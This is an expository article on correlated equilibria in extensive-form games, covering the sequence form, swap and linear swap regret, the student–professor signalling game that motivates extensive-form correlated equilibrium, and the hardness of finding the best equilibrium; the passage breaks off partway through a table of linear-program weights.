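# Linear Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games

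## Extensive-form games, regret and correlated equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes also depend on what other people decide. In its simplest models, called normal-form games, every player picks one action at the same moment, as in rock-paper-scissors, and a table lists what each player earns from every combination of actions. Poker and multi-round auctions fit this model poorly because players move in turn and know different things when they do. The standard model for such games is the extensive-form game, which is played on a tree, with moves in sequence, chance events and private information.

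Correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, is one account of stable play in a game. A player's regret over many repetitions of a game is the extra amount it would have earned by changing its past play according to some fixed rule. When players have low regret, their record of play is close to some kind of correlated equilibrium, and the kind depends on the rules that define their regret. Linear swap regret, which allows every linear rule, lies between the weakest common choice and the strongest. Farina and Pipis (2023), in *Polynomial-Time Linear-Swap Regret Minimization in Imperfect-Information Sequential Games*, count regret-minimising algorithms among the key components of the programs that reached human or superhuman strength at poker, Stratego and Diplomacy.

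### Trees, information sets and plans

Play in an extensive-form game starts at the root of a tree and follows one branch at each node until it reaches a leaf, where every player receives a payoff. At each node before the leaf, either a player chooses the branch or chance picks it at random. Information sets represent private information. Each is a group of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart. For example, a poker player cannot see her opponent's cards, so positions that differ only in those cards belong to the same information set. She must behave the same way at every node in the set, and the same actions must be available at each, since otherwise she could tell the nodes apart.

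The results on linear swap regret assume perfect recall, meaning that no player forgets what it knew or did earlier. All positions in a player's information set then share the same history of that player's own moves, and the sequence form depends on this.

A plan, or pure strategy, fixes one action at each information set the player can reach. Farina and Pipis illustrate the idea with a small decision tree. At information set A the player chooses action 1 or 2. After action 1, events outside the player's control lead to either B, with actions 3 and 4, or C, with actions 5 and 6. After action 2 the player comes to D, with actions 7, 8 and 9. A plan that starts with action 1 needs an answer for both B and C, which makes four plans, and a plan that starts with action 2 needs only an answer for D, which makes three. The total is seven. (A plan that also filled in moves at places it rules out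 would have 24 versions, most of them duplicates in practice.)

Seven is a small number, but the multiplication at B and C makes the number of plans grow quickly in larger games. Suppose chance deals a player one of 20 cards, and the player then bets or folds. The player has 20 information sets and 40 possible moves. A plan specifies a move for every card, so there are $2^{20}$ plans, a little over a million. Each additional card adds two moves and doubles the number of plans.

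### The sequence form

The sequence form avoids the list of plans. It is a strategy written as a vector of the player's own probabilities of playing each sequence of its actions. Perfect recall means that the last move in a sequence pins down all the player's earlier ones, so each sequence needs only the name of one information set and one action. An extra entry, the empty sequence $\varnothing$, stands for having made no move yet. In the small tree the vector $x$ has ten entries (Farina and Pipis write nine in their text, but their equations contain ten), and besides being nonnegative these must satisfy five equations:

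$$
\begin{aligned}
x[\varnothing] &= 1\\
x[\varnothing] &= x[A1]+x[A2]\\
x[A1] &= x[B3]+x[B4]\\
x[A2] &= x[D7]+x[D8]+x[D9]\\
x[A1] &= x[C5]+x[C6]
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose a player chooses action 1 at A with probability 0.6, splits evenly at B, always takes 5 at C, and mixes 7, 8 and 9 at D in proportions one quarter, one quarter and one half. Then $x[A1]=0.6$, both entries at B equal 0.3, $x[C5]=0.6$, and the entries at D are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The entries at B and those at C each sum to 0.6, rather than sharing it, because the player must be ready for either point. Dividing an entry by the sum of the entries at its decision point gives the probability of playing that action on arrival, so the player who reaches B plays 3 with probability $0.3/0.6$.

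A general tree needs one equation for each information set and one for the empty sequence, so the player with 20 cards has 41 numbers and 21 equations instead of about a million plans. The idea goes back to Romanovskii (1962). *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* (von Stengel, 1996) showed that a two-player zero-sum game can then be written as a linear program whose size is proportional to that of the tree.

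In this form, the probability of reaching a given leaf is the product of chance's probabilities along the path and, for each player, the entry for the last sequence that player used. If the other players' strategies are fixed, a player's expected payoff is therefore linear in its own vector $x$ and equals $\langle u, x\rangle$, where $u$ lists the value of each sequence given the others' strategies.

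The compression loses some information. Suppose two players always take action 1 at A. The first then tosses a coin between the plans "3 at B, 5 at C" and "4 at B, 6 at C", and the second tosses a coin between "3 at B, 6 at C" and "4 at B, 5 at C". Both have the same vector, with one half in each of the entries for actions 3, 4, 5 and 6. They also earn the same, since any single play of the game visits only one of B and C. But a rule that reads the whole plan can treat the two players differently, whereas a linear rule acting on the vector gives the same average result for both. This is a large part of why linear rules are easier to handle.

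### Mediators and correlated equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently and none of them gains by changing strategy alone. Correlated equilibrium drops the independence and adds a trusted mediator, which draws a joint plan from a probability distribution that the players know. The mediator privately tells each player only their own part of the plan, as a recommendation they are free to disobey.

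Anagnostides, Farina and Zhang use the game of chicken as an example in their tutorial notes, *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria* (2026). Two drivers approach a crossing. A driver who stops earns 0, a driver who goes while the other stops earns 1, and if both go, each loses 5. There are three Nash equilibria. In two of them, the same driver always goes and the other always stops, which is unfair. In the third, each driver stops with probability 5/6, so they crash on average once in 36 meetings and each earns 0 on average. A mediator can do better by tossing a coin and telling one driver to go and the other to stop, as a traffic light does. Each driver then earns 1/2 on average. A driver who sees red can infer that the other sees green, so stopping is better, and a driver who sees green can likewise infer that it is safe to go.

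Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria differ in when a player decides whether to obey the mediator. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, which Moulin and Vial introduced in 1978, no player would rather opt out beforehand and play one fixed action. Anagnostides and colleagues separate the two notions with a game in which each player has four actions. Both players earn 2 if both play 1 or if both play 2. A player who answers the other's 1 with 3, or the other's 2 with 4, earns 3, and every other payoff is 0. Suppose the mediator tosses a coin and recommends either action 1 to both players or action 2 to both. A player who obeys earns 2. A player who opts out in advance and plays action 3 earns 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average, and no other fixed action does better, so the recommendation is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who hears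 the recommendation first can play 3 when told 1 and 4 when told 2, and earn 3 every time.

Coarse correlated equilibrium needs some binding commitment to make sense, and even then it can be very permissive. Some of these equilibria consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, which earn less than some alternative whatever the other players do.

Both definitions carry over to a tree if each plan counts as a single action. Write $\Pi_i$ for player $i$'s plans, $x_{-i}$ for the plans of everyone else and $\mu$ for the mediator's distribution over joint plans. A deviation $\phi$ is a rule that turns the recommended strategy into the one actually played. The distribution $\mu$ is stable against $\phi$ if

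$$
\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[u_i(x_i,x_{-i})\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[u_i(\phi(x_i),x_{-i})\big].
$$

In a normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE), this holds for every player and every function $\phi$ from $\Pi_i$ to itself. In a normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium (NFCCE), it only needs to hold for constant $\phi$, which ignore the recommendation. *Mediator Interpretation and Faster Learning Algorithms for Linear Correlated Equilibria* (Zhang, Farina and Sandholm, 2024) describes the difference by what a deviating player may ask the mediator. In an NFCE the player learns its whole recommended plan before play starts, and in an NFCCE it learns nothing.

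Extensive-form games also have equilibrium notions between correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium. One is extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE), where the mediator reveals each recommended move only when the player reaches the corresponding information set. More broadly, any set $\Phi$ of deviations defines a Φ-equilibrium, a distribution from which no player can gain by using a deviation in $\Phi$. Enlarging $\Phi$ can only shrink the set of equilibria.

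### Regret, and what low regret guarantees

Nothing so far explains where the mediator comes from. Learning supplies an answer. Suppose the players repeat a game for $T$ rounds, and in round $t$ one of them draws its plan from a distribution $\pi^{(t)}$. Let $u^{(t)}$ be the payoff vector that the others' behaviour produces in that round. The player's Φ-regret is how much more it would have earned by applying the best single deviation from $\Phi$ in every round:

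$$
\Phi\text{-Reg}(T)\;=\;\max_{\phi\in\Phi}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi^{(t)}}\big\langle u^{(t)},\,\phi(x)-x\big\rangle .
$$

The deviation may depend on what the player did but not on the round. *From External to Internal Regret* (Blum and Mansour, 2007) gives the example of an investor who regrets not having bought Microsoft each time he bought IBM. Φ-regret does not count his failure to pick the best stock each day. If $\Phi$ contains only constant deviations, Φ-regret is external regret, which compares the player with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. It becomes swap regret when $\Phi$ contains every function from strategies to strategies. A learning algorithm has no Φ-regret if $\Phi\text{-Reg}(T)/T$ tends to zero whatever the other players do.

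Swap regret can be much larger than external regret. Anagnostides and colleagues describe a learner with three actions, exactly one of which has payoff 1 in each round. The successful action cycles through 3, 2, 1, while the learner cycles through 3, 1, 2. The learner succeeds in one round out of three, as it would with any fixed action, so its external regret is zero. It would have succeeded in every round if it had swapped actions 1 and 2 throughout, so its swap regret is $2T/3$.

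Now suppose every player finishes with average Φ-regret of at most $\varepsilon$. Let $\mu$ be the record of play: pick one of the $T$ rounds uniformly at random, then draw each player's plan independently from the distribution it used in that round. Then $\mu$ is an $\varepsilon$-approximate Φ-equilibrium, meaning that no deviation in $\Phi$ gains any player more than $\varepsilon$. To prove it, fix a player $i$ and a deviation $\phi$ in that player's set. Within one round the others' draws are independent of $i$'s, so the expected payoff of any plan $x$ is $\langle u_i^{(t)},x\rangle$. Averaging over the rounds gives

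$$
\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[u_i(\phi(x_i),x_{-i})-u_i(x_i,x_{-i})\big]
=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_i^{(t)}}\big\langle u_i^{(t)},\phi(x)-x\big\rangle
\;\le\;\frac{\Phi\text{-Reg}_i(T)}{T}\;\le\;\varepsilon .
$$

The players' shared history takes the place of a mediator. Their moves are independent within each round, but the shared history correlates them across the record as a whole. The guarantee applies to that record, and not necessarily to the strategies in the last round.

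The strength of the guarantee depends on $\Phi$. For example, two players in the four-action game who alternate between both playing 1 and both playing 2 have no external regret but an average swap regret of 1.

### From calibrated forecasts to swap regret

Hannan showed in 1957 that a player can drive its average external regret to zero against any opponents. Learning rules that lead to correlated equilibrium came forty years later. In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, Foster and Vohra (1997) supposed that each player forecasts the other's next move and plays a best reply to the forecast. The forecasts need only be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. The empirical distribution of play then approaches the set of correlated equilibria. In almost every game,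 any correlated equilibrium can arise this way, so calibration alone does not guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium. No deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated against every possible sequence of moves, but Foster and Vohra constructed a randomised one that is.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) introduced a simpler procedure, regret matching, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*. A player who has just played $j$ calculates what it would have earned by playing each alternative $k$ every time it had played $j$. If that exceeds its actual total, it switches to $k$ with probability proportional to the difference, which is its regret for not having played $k$. Otherwise it plays $j$ again. When everyone follows this rule, the empirical distribution of play converges with probability one to the set of correlated equilibria, though not necessarily to any single equilibrium.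 The result depends on how the other players behave, because an adversary who knows the rule can keep a lone user's regret positive. A more complex variant in the same paper removes this weakness. Hart and Mas-Colell also proved that the empirical distribution approaches the set of correlated equilibria if and only if these regrets vanish for every player.

Greenwald and Jafari (2003), in *A General Class of No-Regret Algorithms and Game-Theoretic Equilibria*, unify external regret and internal regret (regret for replacing one action by another) in the framework of Φ-regret and Φ-equilibria. Correlated equilibrium is the tightest equilibrium that learning reaches in their framework.

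Blum and Mansour then showed how to turn any algorithm for external regret into one for swap regret. A learner with $N$ actions runs $N$ copies of the algorithm. In each round copy $i$ proposes a distribution $q_i$ over actions, and the learner plays a distribution $p$ that satisfies $p_j=\sum_i p_i q_{i,j}$ for every action $j$. It then gives copy $i$ the round's losses scaled by $p_i$, so that copy $i$ limits the regret from playing $i$ when another action would have been better. Because of the condition on $p$, the copies' losses add up to the learner's own, so the swap regret is at most the sum of the copies' external regrets. This gives a bound of order $\sqrt{TN\log N}$, even though there are $N^N$ swap functions. Reaching average swap regret $\varepsilon$ takes about $N\log N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, compared with $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ for external regret.

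### Why listing the plans fails on trees

On a tree, the actions in these methods are plans, and $N$ is exponential in the size of the tree. For the player with 20 cards, regret matching must store a number for every ordered pair of plans, about a trillion numbers. The method of Blum and Mansour needs a million copies of its subroutine and, constants aside, well over a billion rounds to reduce average swap regret to 0.1. Solving for the equilibrium directly is also impractical, because the linear program for correlated equilibria in a one-shot game has one variable for each combination of actions, which means $2^{40}$ variables for two players with 20 cards each. External regret avoids this problem because its bound grows only with $\log N$, and algorithms such as counterfactual regret minimisation, popular in poker research, work on the tree without listing plans.

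Low internal regret is a very weak requirement on a tree, where the number of plans $N$ is large. It covers only the $N(N-1)$ replacements of one plan by another. A player who picks a plan uniformly at random uses each one with probability $1/N$, so any such replacement changes its average payoff by at most $1/N$ when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. This player has negligible internal regret without having learned anything, and its swap regret can be up to $N$ times larger.

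Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that on some game trees, any learner, even one with unlimited computing power, must play exponentially many rounds before its average swap regret falls below a certain inverse polynomial in the size of the problem. It is still unknown whether a method other than learning can efficiently compute an NFCE of an extensive-form game.

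## The signalling game that introduced extensive-form correlated equilibrium

Correlated equilibrium on game trees leads to NP-hard problems. *Computationally efficient coordination in game trees* (Forges and von Stengel, 2002) responded by proposing extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE), in which the mediator still chooses all its recommendations before play but delays each one until the player needs it. *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2008) contains a signalling game in which two players each move once. In that game, the delay raises the probability of acceptance from 0 to 3/4.

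### The student and the professor

A student applies to work with a professor. She is good or bad with probability 1/2 each, and only she learns which. She then sends one of two signals, X or Y, which have no meaning of their own and don't affect the payoffs. The professor sees the signal but not her type, and accepts or rejects her. If he accepts a good student, she earns 4 and he earns 10. If he accepts a bad one, she earns 6 and he earns nothing. If he rejects her, she earns nothing and he earns 6, whatever her type.

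The student always wants a place. The professor wants to accept only if the student is good with probability at least 3/5, because his expected payoff from accepting is then at least $10\times 3/5=6$, which is what he gets from rejecting. Without further evidence the probability is 1/2, so he rejects. The signals can provide evidence only if good and bad students use them differently.

Each player has two information sets (her two types, his two signals) and therefore four plans. Averaging over the two types gives this table, with the student's payoff first:

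| Student's plan | Accept both | Accept only X | Accept only Y | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X if good, X if bad | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| X if good, Y if bad | 5, 5 | 2, 8 | 3, 3 | 0, 6 |
| Y if good, X if bad | 5, 5 | 3, 3 | 2, 8 | 0, 6 |
| Y if good, Y if bad | 5, 5 | 0, 6 | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |

In the second row, for example, a professor who accepts only X admits the good student and rejects the bad one, so the average payoffs are $(4+0)/2=2$ and $(10+6)/2=8$. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, describe the same game with a job applicant who sends either an eager cover letter or a generic one.

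### Why every NFCE rejects the student

In an NFCE the student hears her whole plan before she learns her type. If the plan is "X if good, Y if bad", she knows which signal a good student would send and can send it even if she turns out to be bad. Bad students therefore copy any signal that persuades the professor until it no longer persuades him.

The table turns this into a proof. The professor never hears "accept both", because it always earns him 5 and rejecting both always earns him 6. Let the mediator put these probabilities on the plans that accept exactly one signal:

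| Student's plan | Accept only X | Accept only Y |
|---|---|---|
| X if good, X if bad | $p$ | $q$ |
| X if good, Y if bad | $a$ | $b$ |
| Y if good, X if bad | $c$ | $d$ |
| Y if good, Y if bad | $r$ | $s$ |

The column for "reject both" does not affect the student's incentives, since she earns nothing there whatever she does. If she hears "X if good, Y if bad", obeying is worth $2a+3b$, always sending X is worth $5a$, and always sending Y is worth $5b$. Obeying is best only if $b\ge a$ and $a\ge b$, so $a=b$. The same comparison for "Y if good, X if bad" gives $c=d$. A student who hears "always X" must not prefer "always Y", so $p\ge q$, and likewise $s\ge r$.

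Now take the professor. When he hears "accept only X", obeying must earn him at least as much as rejecting everyone:

$$5p+8a+3c+6r\;\ge\;6(p+a+c+r),\qquad\text{so}\qquad 2a\;\ge\;p+3c .$$

When he hears "accept only Y", the same condition gives $2d\ge 3b+s$, which is $2c\ge 3a+s$ because $a=b$ and $c=d$. Adding the two inequalities gives

$$0\;\ge\;a+c+p+s .$$

Probabilities cannot be negative, so all four are zero, and the relations above make $b$, $d$, $q$ and $r$ zero too. Only "reject both" remains, so the payoffs are (0, 6) in every NFCE. In one such equilibrium, the student always sends X and the professor always rejects.

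### The same mediator, with delayed signals

Now let the mediator tell the student only the signal for the type she actually has. It tosses a coin to decide which signal the professor will accept. It recommends that signal to a good student, and it recommends a signal to a bad student by a separate coin toss. This puts probability 1/4 on each of four joint plans:

| Student's plan | Professor's plan | Payoffs |
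|---|---|---|
| X if good, X if bad | Accept only X | 5, 5 |
| X if good, Y if bad | Accept only X | 2, 8 |
| Y if good, X if bad | Accept only Y | 2, 8 |
| Y if good, Y if bad | Accept only Y | 5, 5 |

The student's average payoff is 3.5 and the professor's is 6.5, both higher than in any NFCE. Neither wants to disobey, and we can verify this by checking each recommendation at each information set. The cases with Y are symmetric to those with X.

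| Who decides | Recommendation | What the player can infer | Obeying earns | Disobeying earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good student | Send X | The professor accepts X and rejects Y | 4 | 0 |
| Bad student | Send X | The professor is equally likely to accept only X or only Y | 3 | 3 |
| Professor who sees X | Accept | The student is good with probability 2/3 | 6⅔ | 6 |
| Professor who sees X | Reject | The student is bad | 6 | 0 |

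Of the two joint plans in which the professor accepts X, a good student sends X in both and a bad student in only one. The types are equally likely, so a student who sends X under these plans is good with probability 2/3, which is above the threshold of 3/5. An equilibrium requires only that the bad student cannot gain by deviating, so her indifference is enough.

The accepted signal works like a password that the mediator gives to good students and bad students have to guess. With $n$ signals instead of two, a bad student would guess right with probability $1/n$, and the payoffs would be $2+3/n$ for the student and $8-3/n$ for the professor. As $n$ grows, these payoffs approach (2, 8), which is what the two would get if the professor could tell the types apart.

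The equilibrium depends on the delay, because a student who heard both signals in advance could send the good student's signal whatever her type and raise her payoff from 3.5 to 5. Farina and Pipis point out that this copying rule is linear in her sequence-form strategy, so the distribution is not a linear correlated equilibrium.

### The formal definition and the trigger deviation

The table of incentives has one row for each pair of an information set and a recommended move, and the general definition has the same structure. Farina, Celli and colleagues state the definition in terms of trigger agents in *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2021), and credit the idea to Gordon and colleagues (2008) and Dudík and Gordon (2009).

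A trigger deviation consists of an information set $I$, a move $a$ at $I$, and a plan $y$ for $I$ and everything below it. The player obeys every recommendation until the mediator recommends $a$ at $I$, then ignores the mediator and follows $y$. In the signalling game, one of the professor's trigger deviations is "reject if you see X and hear 'accept', and otherwise obey".

To write the test as an inequality, let $Z_I$ be the leaves below $I$ and $Z_{Ia}$ the leaves below move $a$ at $I$. For a leaf $z$, let $c(z)$ be the product of chance's probabilities on the path to it. Write $x_i\to z$ if player $i$'s plan picks all of $i$'s moves on that path, $x_{-i}\to z$ if the same holds for everyone else, and $x_i\to Ia$ if $i$'s plan leads to $I$ and picks $a$ there. Finally, let $y[z]$ be 1 if $y$ picks all of $i$'s moves from $I$ to $z$, and 0 otherwise. The distribution $\mu$ is an EFCE if,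 for every player $i$, every $I$ and $a$, and every $y$,

$$
\sum_{z\in Z_{Ia}} c(z)\,u_i(z)\,\Pr_\mu\big[x_i\to z,\;x_{-i}\to z\big]
\;\ge\;
\sum_{z\in Z_I} c(z)\,u_i(z)\,\Pr_\mu\big[x_i\to Ia,\;x_{-i}\to z\big]\,y[z].
$$

The left side is the payoff from obeying and the right side is the payoff from switching to $y$. Both count only plays in which the player reaches $I$ and hears $a$. For the professor who sees X and hears "accept", obeying gives $10\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=2.5$ and switching to rejection gives $6\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+6\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14=2.25$. Dividing both by 3/8, the probability of this situation, gives the $6\tfrac23$ and 6 in the table. In an $\varepsilon$-approximate EFCE, the right side may exceed the left by at most $\varepsilon$.

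Checking single triggers is enough, even though a player could plan something more elaborate, such as disobeying in several different situations. Until a player first disobeys, the past recommendations are the player's own past moves, which the information set already determines under perfect recall. The decision to disobey can therefore depend only on the current information set and recommendation. After disobeying, the player receives no further recommendations and has to follow some fixed plan. Any deviation is thus a collection of triggers, at most one of which is activated in any play. Its total gain is the sum of their separate gains, so it can be positive only if some single trigger has a positive gain.

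This keeps the list of tests short. The signalling game has eight pairs of information set and recommended move. The player with 20 cards from the previous section has 40 such pairs, compared with about a trillion ordered pairs of plans. If the tree continues below $I$, there may be many plans $y$, but a player can find the best one by working backwards from the leaves.

The pairwise form is also convenient for a mediator that has to learn the game. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) study a mediator that does not know the players' payoffs and sees only how each play of the game went. It estimates differences in continuation value between moves at an information set, and they prove that these differences are enough to evaluate every EFCE constraint. The mediator then uses recommendations and payments to steer regret-minimizing learners towards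 its preferred EFCE. Over $T$ rounds, the average payment shrinks at a rate of about $T^{-1/8}$.

### What the delay adds

When the mediator delays its recommendations, players have less information on which to base a deviation, so every NFCE remains an equilibrium. But the signalling game has an equilibrium with delayed recommendations that is not an NFCE.

In games where players move several times, delay also lets the mediator reward obedience with information. Suppose a worker first chooses whether to work or shirk, and shirking saves her 1. Later she guesses which of two numbers a colleague has picked, and a correct guess earns her 3. The colleague's payoff does not depend on his number, so he will pick whichever one the mediator recommends. The mediator picks the number at random, recommends work, and reveals the number to the worker only at the information set that follows work. Working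 then earns 3, while shirking earns $1+1.5=2.5$ on average. In an NFCE she would hear the number at the start, so she could shirk and still guess correctly, for a total of 4. She never works in any NFCE, because shirking and making the same guess always earns 1 more.

### The agent form

In an older notion, the agent-form correlated equilibrium that Forges introduced in 1993, recommendations also arrive one at a time. A separate agent decides at each information set, even where several sets belong to the same player. As a result, according to Cheval and colleagues, a player may deviate at only one information set and must follow the recommendations after that.

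The restriction makes no difference to the student and the professor, who each move once in any play, but in longer games it can let bad advice count as an equilibrium. Consider a single player who can stop and earn 0 or continue to a second choice between L, which earns −1, and R, which earns 1. The mediator recommends stopping at the first choice and would recommend L at the second. The agent at the first choice expects −1 from continuing, so it stops. The agent at the second choice never gets to move, so it cannot gain by deviating. This is an agent-form correlated equilibrium, although the player could earn 1 by continuing and choosing R. It is not an EFCE, because a trigger deviation can change both moves. Every EFCE is an agent-form correlated equilibrium, since disobeying once is one of the deviations available to a player in an EFCE.

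### Mediators that listen

In 1986, Forges and Myerson had each instead used a mediator that receives messages as well as sending them. Zhang and Sandholm (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, define the resulting communication equilibrium for game trees. On reaching an information set, a player sends the mediator a message, which may be false or empty. The mediator replies based on everything that all players have sent so far, and the player then moves. A communication equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this enlarged game. By the revelation principle, it is enough to consider equilibria in which players report their information truthfully, the mediator replies with a recommended move, and the players follow it. Von Stengel and Forges proved the corresponding principle for EFCE, so a mediator there can achieve with recommended moves anything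 it could achieve with other signals.

Letting the student report her type to the mediator does not help her. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the professor accepts a good student when both types report truthfully, and $\beta$ the probability that he accepts a bad one. A bad student can claim to be good and then follow the mediator's instructions for good students, so $\beta\ge\alpha$. Similarly, a good student can claim to be bad, so $\alpha\ge\beta$. The professor therefore accepts both types equally often and earns $6-\alpha$ on average. He could earn 6 by rejecting everyone, so $\alpha=0$. Every communication equilibrium therefore ends in rejection, as does every NFCE.

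In other games, players can earn more with a mediator that takes reports from them. Suppose chance tosses a coin, one player sees it, the other has to guess it, and both earn 1 if the guess is right. If the first player can report the result to the mediator, the mediator can pass it on and the second player always guesses correctly. In an EFCE, the mediator fixes its recommended guess before the toss, so the guess is right only half the time. So neither set of equilibrium outcomes contains the other.

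The difference is whether the mediator can rely on what the player reports. In an EFCE, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, a player who reaches a decision point must report that point to the mediator and cannot lie about it. Zhang and Sandholm add that the mediator in an EFCE has imperfect recall. It knows the information set of the player it is advising but forgets it when advising another player.

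### Reasons for the definition and objections to it

Von Stengel and Forges had two main reasons for their choice. EFCE stays close to Aumann's original idea, since the device still generates all its recommendations before play and takes no messages from the players. It is also easier to compute. For two players with perfect recall and no chance moves, a polynomial number of constraints describes every EFCE, which is impossible for NFCE unless P = NP. (The signalling game itself opens with a chance move, so it falls outside this class.)

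Zhang and Sandholm object that this makes EFCE mainly a computational convenience. They argue that a mediator such as a ride-sharing company or an online marketplace can remember what one party tells it and use that to advise another, so communication equilibrium describes such a mediator better. They also prove that the best communication equilibrium can be found in polynomial time, while finding the best EFCE is NP-hard in general.

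Delaying the recommendations is also difficult in practice. *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (2019) suggests putting them in sealed envelopes, each to be opened by its owner only at the relevant information set, and mentions cryptographic techniques for making the envelopes. In the signalling game, a bad student must not be able to open the good student's envelope, so something has to verify the student's type. If the student could prove her type to a mediator with a memory, the mediator could tell the professor to accept her when she is good. That would give payoffs of (2, 8), and the professor would prefer it to the EFCE. Zhang and Sandholm call such an arrangement, in which players may stay silent but cannot lie, a full-certification equilibrium.

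These objections matter most when somebody is designing a mediator, and less when players learn by repeating a game, because then nobody has to hand out envelopes or check types.

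## Computing one equilibrium and computing the best one

In the signalling game, the two players' payoffs add up to 6 in the EFCE where the professor always rejects, and to 10 in an EFCE with delayed recommendations. Ten is the highest possible total, since admitting a good student adds 8 to the sum and admitting a bad one adds nothing. An algorithm guaranteed only to find an EFCE could return either, so finding any equilibrium is a different problem from finding the one with the highest total payoff. Complexity theorists usually turn the second problem into the yes-or-no question of whether some equilibrium has a total above a given threshold.

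For a game written out as a table, the ordinary linear program for correlated equilibria finds one equilibrium, and adding the total payoff as the objective finds the best one. For a game given as a tree, that program becomes exponentially large, and the two problems differ in difficulty.

### A linear program for two players without chance moves

Von Stengel and Forges found a compact program for the best EFCE in two-player games with perfect recall and no chance moves. Its variables are weights $\xi[\sigma,\tau]$, each the probability that the mediator's joint plan contains every move in player 1's sequence $\sigma$ and player 2's sequence $\tau$. The program includes weights only for relevant pairs, in which one sequence is empty or some path through the tree visits the last information sets of both. The number of weights is at most the product of the two players' numbers of sequences.

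The consistency constraints require the weights to be nonnegative and to add up as they do in the sequence form:

$$
\xi[\varnothing,\varnothing]=1,\qquad \sum_{a}\xi[Ia,\tau]=\xi[\sigma_I,\tau].
$$

Here $I$ is an information set of player 1, $a$ runs over the moves at $I$, $\sigma_I$ is the sequence that leads to $I$, and $\tau$ is any sequence that forms relevant pairs with those moves. Player 2 has the same constraints with the roles exchanged.

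The incentive constraints express the trigger deviations. When player 1 hears $a$ at $I$, the weights $\xi[Ia,\tau]$ contain everything she can infer about player 2's plan, so they determine her best way of disobeying. For each information set $J$ from $I$ downwards, let $v_{Ia}(J)$ be a variable that is at least as large as anything she could earn from $J$ onwards after ignoring the mediator. Writing $\sigma_i(z)$ for player $i$'s sequence on the path to leaf $z$, the constraints are

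$$
\sum_{z\in Z_{Ia}}u_1(z)\,\xi[\sigma_1(z),\sigma_2(z)]\;\ge\;v_{Ia}(I),
$$

$$
v_{Ia}(J)\;\ge\;\sum_{z:\,\sigma_1(z)=Jb}u_1(z)\,\xi[Ia,\sigma_2(z)]\;+\sum_{K\text{ next after }Jb}v_{Ia}(K)\quad\text{for every move } b \text{ at } J .
$$

The lower line finds the best way to disobey by working backwards from the leaves, and the upper line requires that obeying earn at least as much.

The worker who guesses her colleague's number is in a game of this kind. In the equilibrium where the mediator rewards work by telling her the number, $\xi[\text{work},1]=\xi[\text{work},2]=1/2$, and obeying earns 3. A worker who shirks earns 4 with a right guess and 1 with a wrong one, so $v$ must be at least $4\,\xi[\text{work},1]+\xi[\text{work},2]$ and at least $\xi[\text{work},1]+4\,\xi[\text{work},2]$. Both equal 2.5, which is less than the 3 from obeying. The objective can be any linear function of the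 weights. An employer who cares only about work would maximise $\xi[\text{work},\varnothing]$ and get 1. If the colleague always earns 0, maximising the total payoff gives 4, from an equilibrium in which the worker always shirks and guesses right.

The program is correct because, in these games, every set of weights that satisfies the consistency constraints comes from a probability distribution over joint plans.

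### Chance moves and the reduction from SAT

That property fails when the game has chance moves. Von Stengel and Forges proved that finding the best EFCE is then NP-hard, by showing that a fast algorithm for it would also solve SAT. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes all its clauses true. Each clause is a list of literals (variables or negated variables) joined by "or".

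Given a formula with $n$ clauses, chance picks one uniformly at random. One player, the picker, sees the clause and picks a literal from it. The other player, the setter, sees only which variable the literal contains and sets that variable to true or false. Both earn 1 if this makes the literal true, and 0 otherwise.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, the mediator recommends it to the setter and a true literal in each clause to the picker. Both always earn 1, the most the game can pay, so nobody can gain by disobeying and the total is 2. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the setter's plan, which fixes a value for every variable, makes at least one clause false. When chance picks that clause, every literal the picker could choose is false and both earn 0. This happens with probability at least $1/n$, so every joint plan gives a total of at most $2(1-1/n)$. A mediator can only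 average over joint plans, so it cannot exceed this bound.

Take the three clauses $x\vee y$, $\neg x\vee y$ and $x\vee\neg y$. Setting both variables to true satisfies them all, and the picker can choose $x$, $y$ and $x$, for a total of 2. Adding the clause $\neg x\vee\neg y$ makes the formula unsatisfiable, because each assignment now fails exactly one clause:

| Setter's plan | False clause | Highest total |
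|---|---|---|
| $x$ true, $y$ true | $\neg x\vee\neg y$ | 1.5 |
| $x$ true, $y$ false | $\neg x\vee y$ | 1.5 |
| $x$ false, $y$ true | $x\vee\neg y$ | 1.5 |
| $x$ false, $y$ false | $x\vee y$ | 1.5 |

The linear program gives the wrong answer for this formula. It allows the following weights for the clause $x\vee y$:

| | $x$ true | $x$ false | $y$ true | $y$ false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks $x$ | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
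| Picks $y$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

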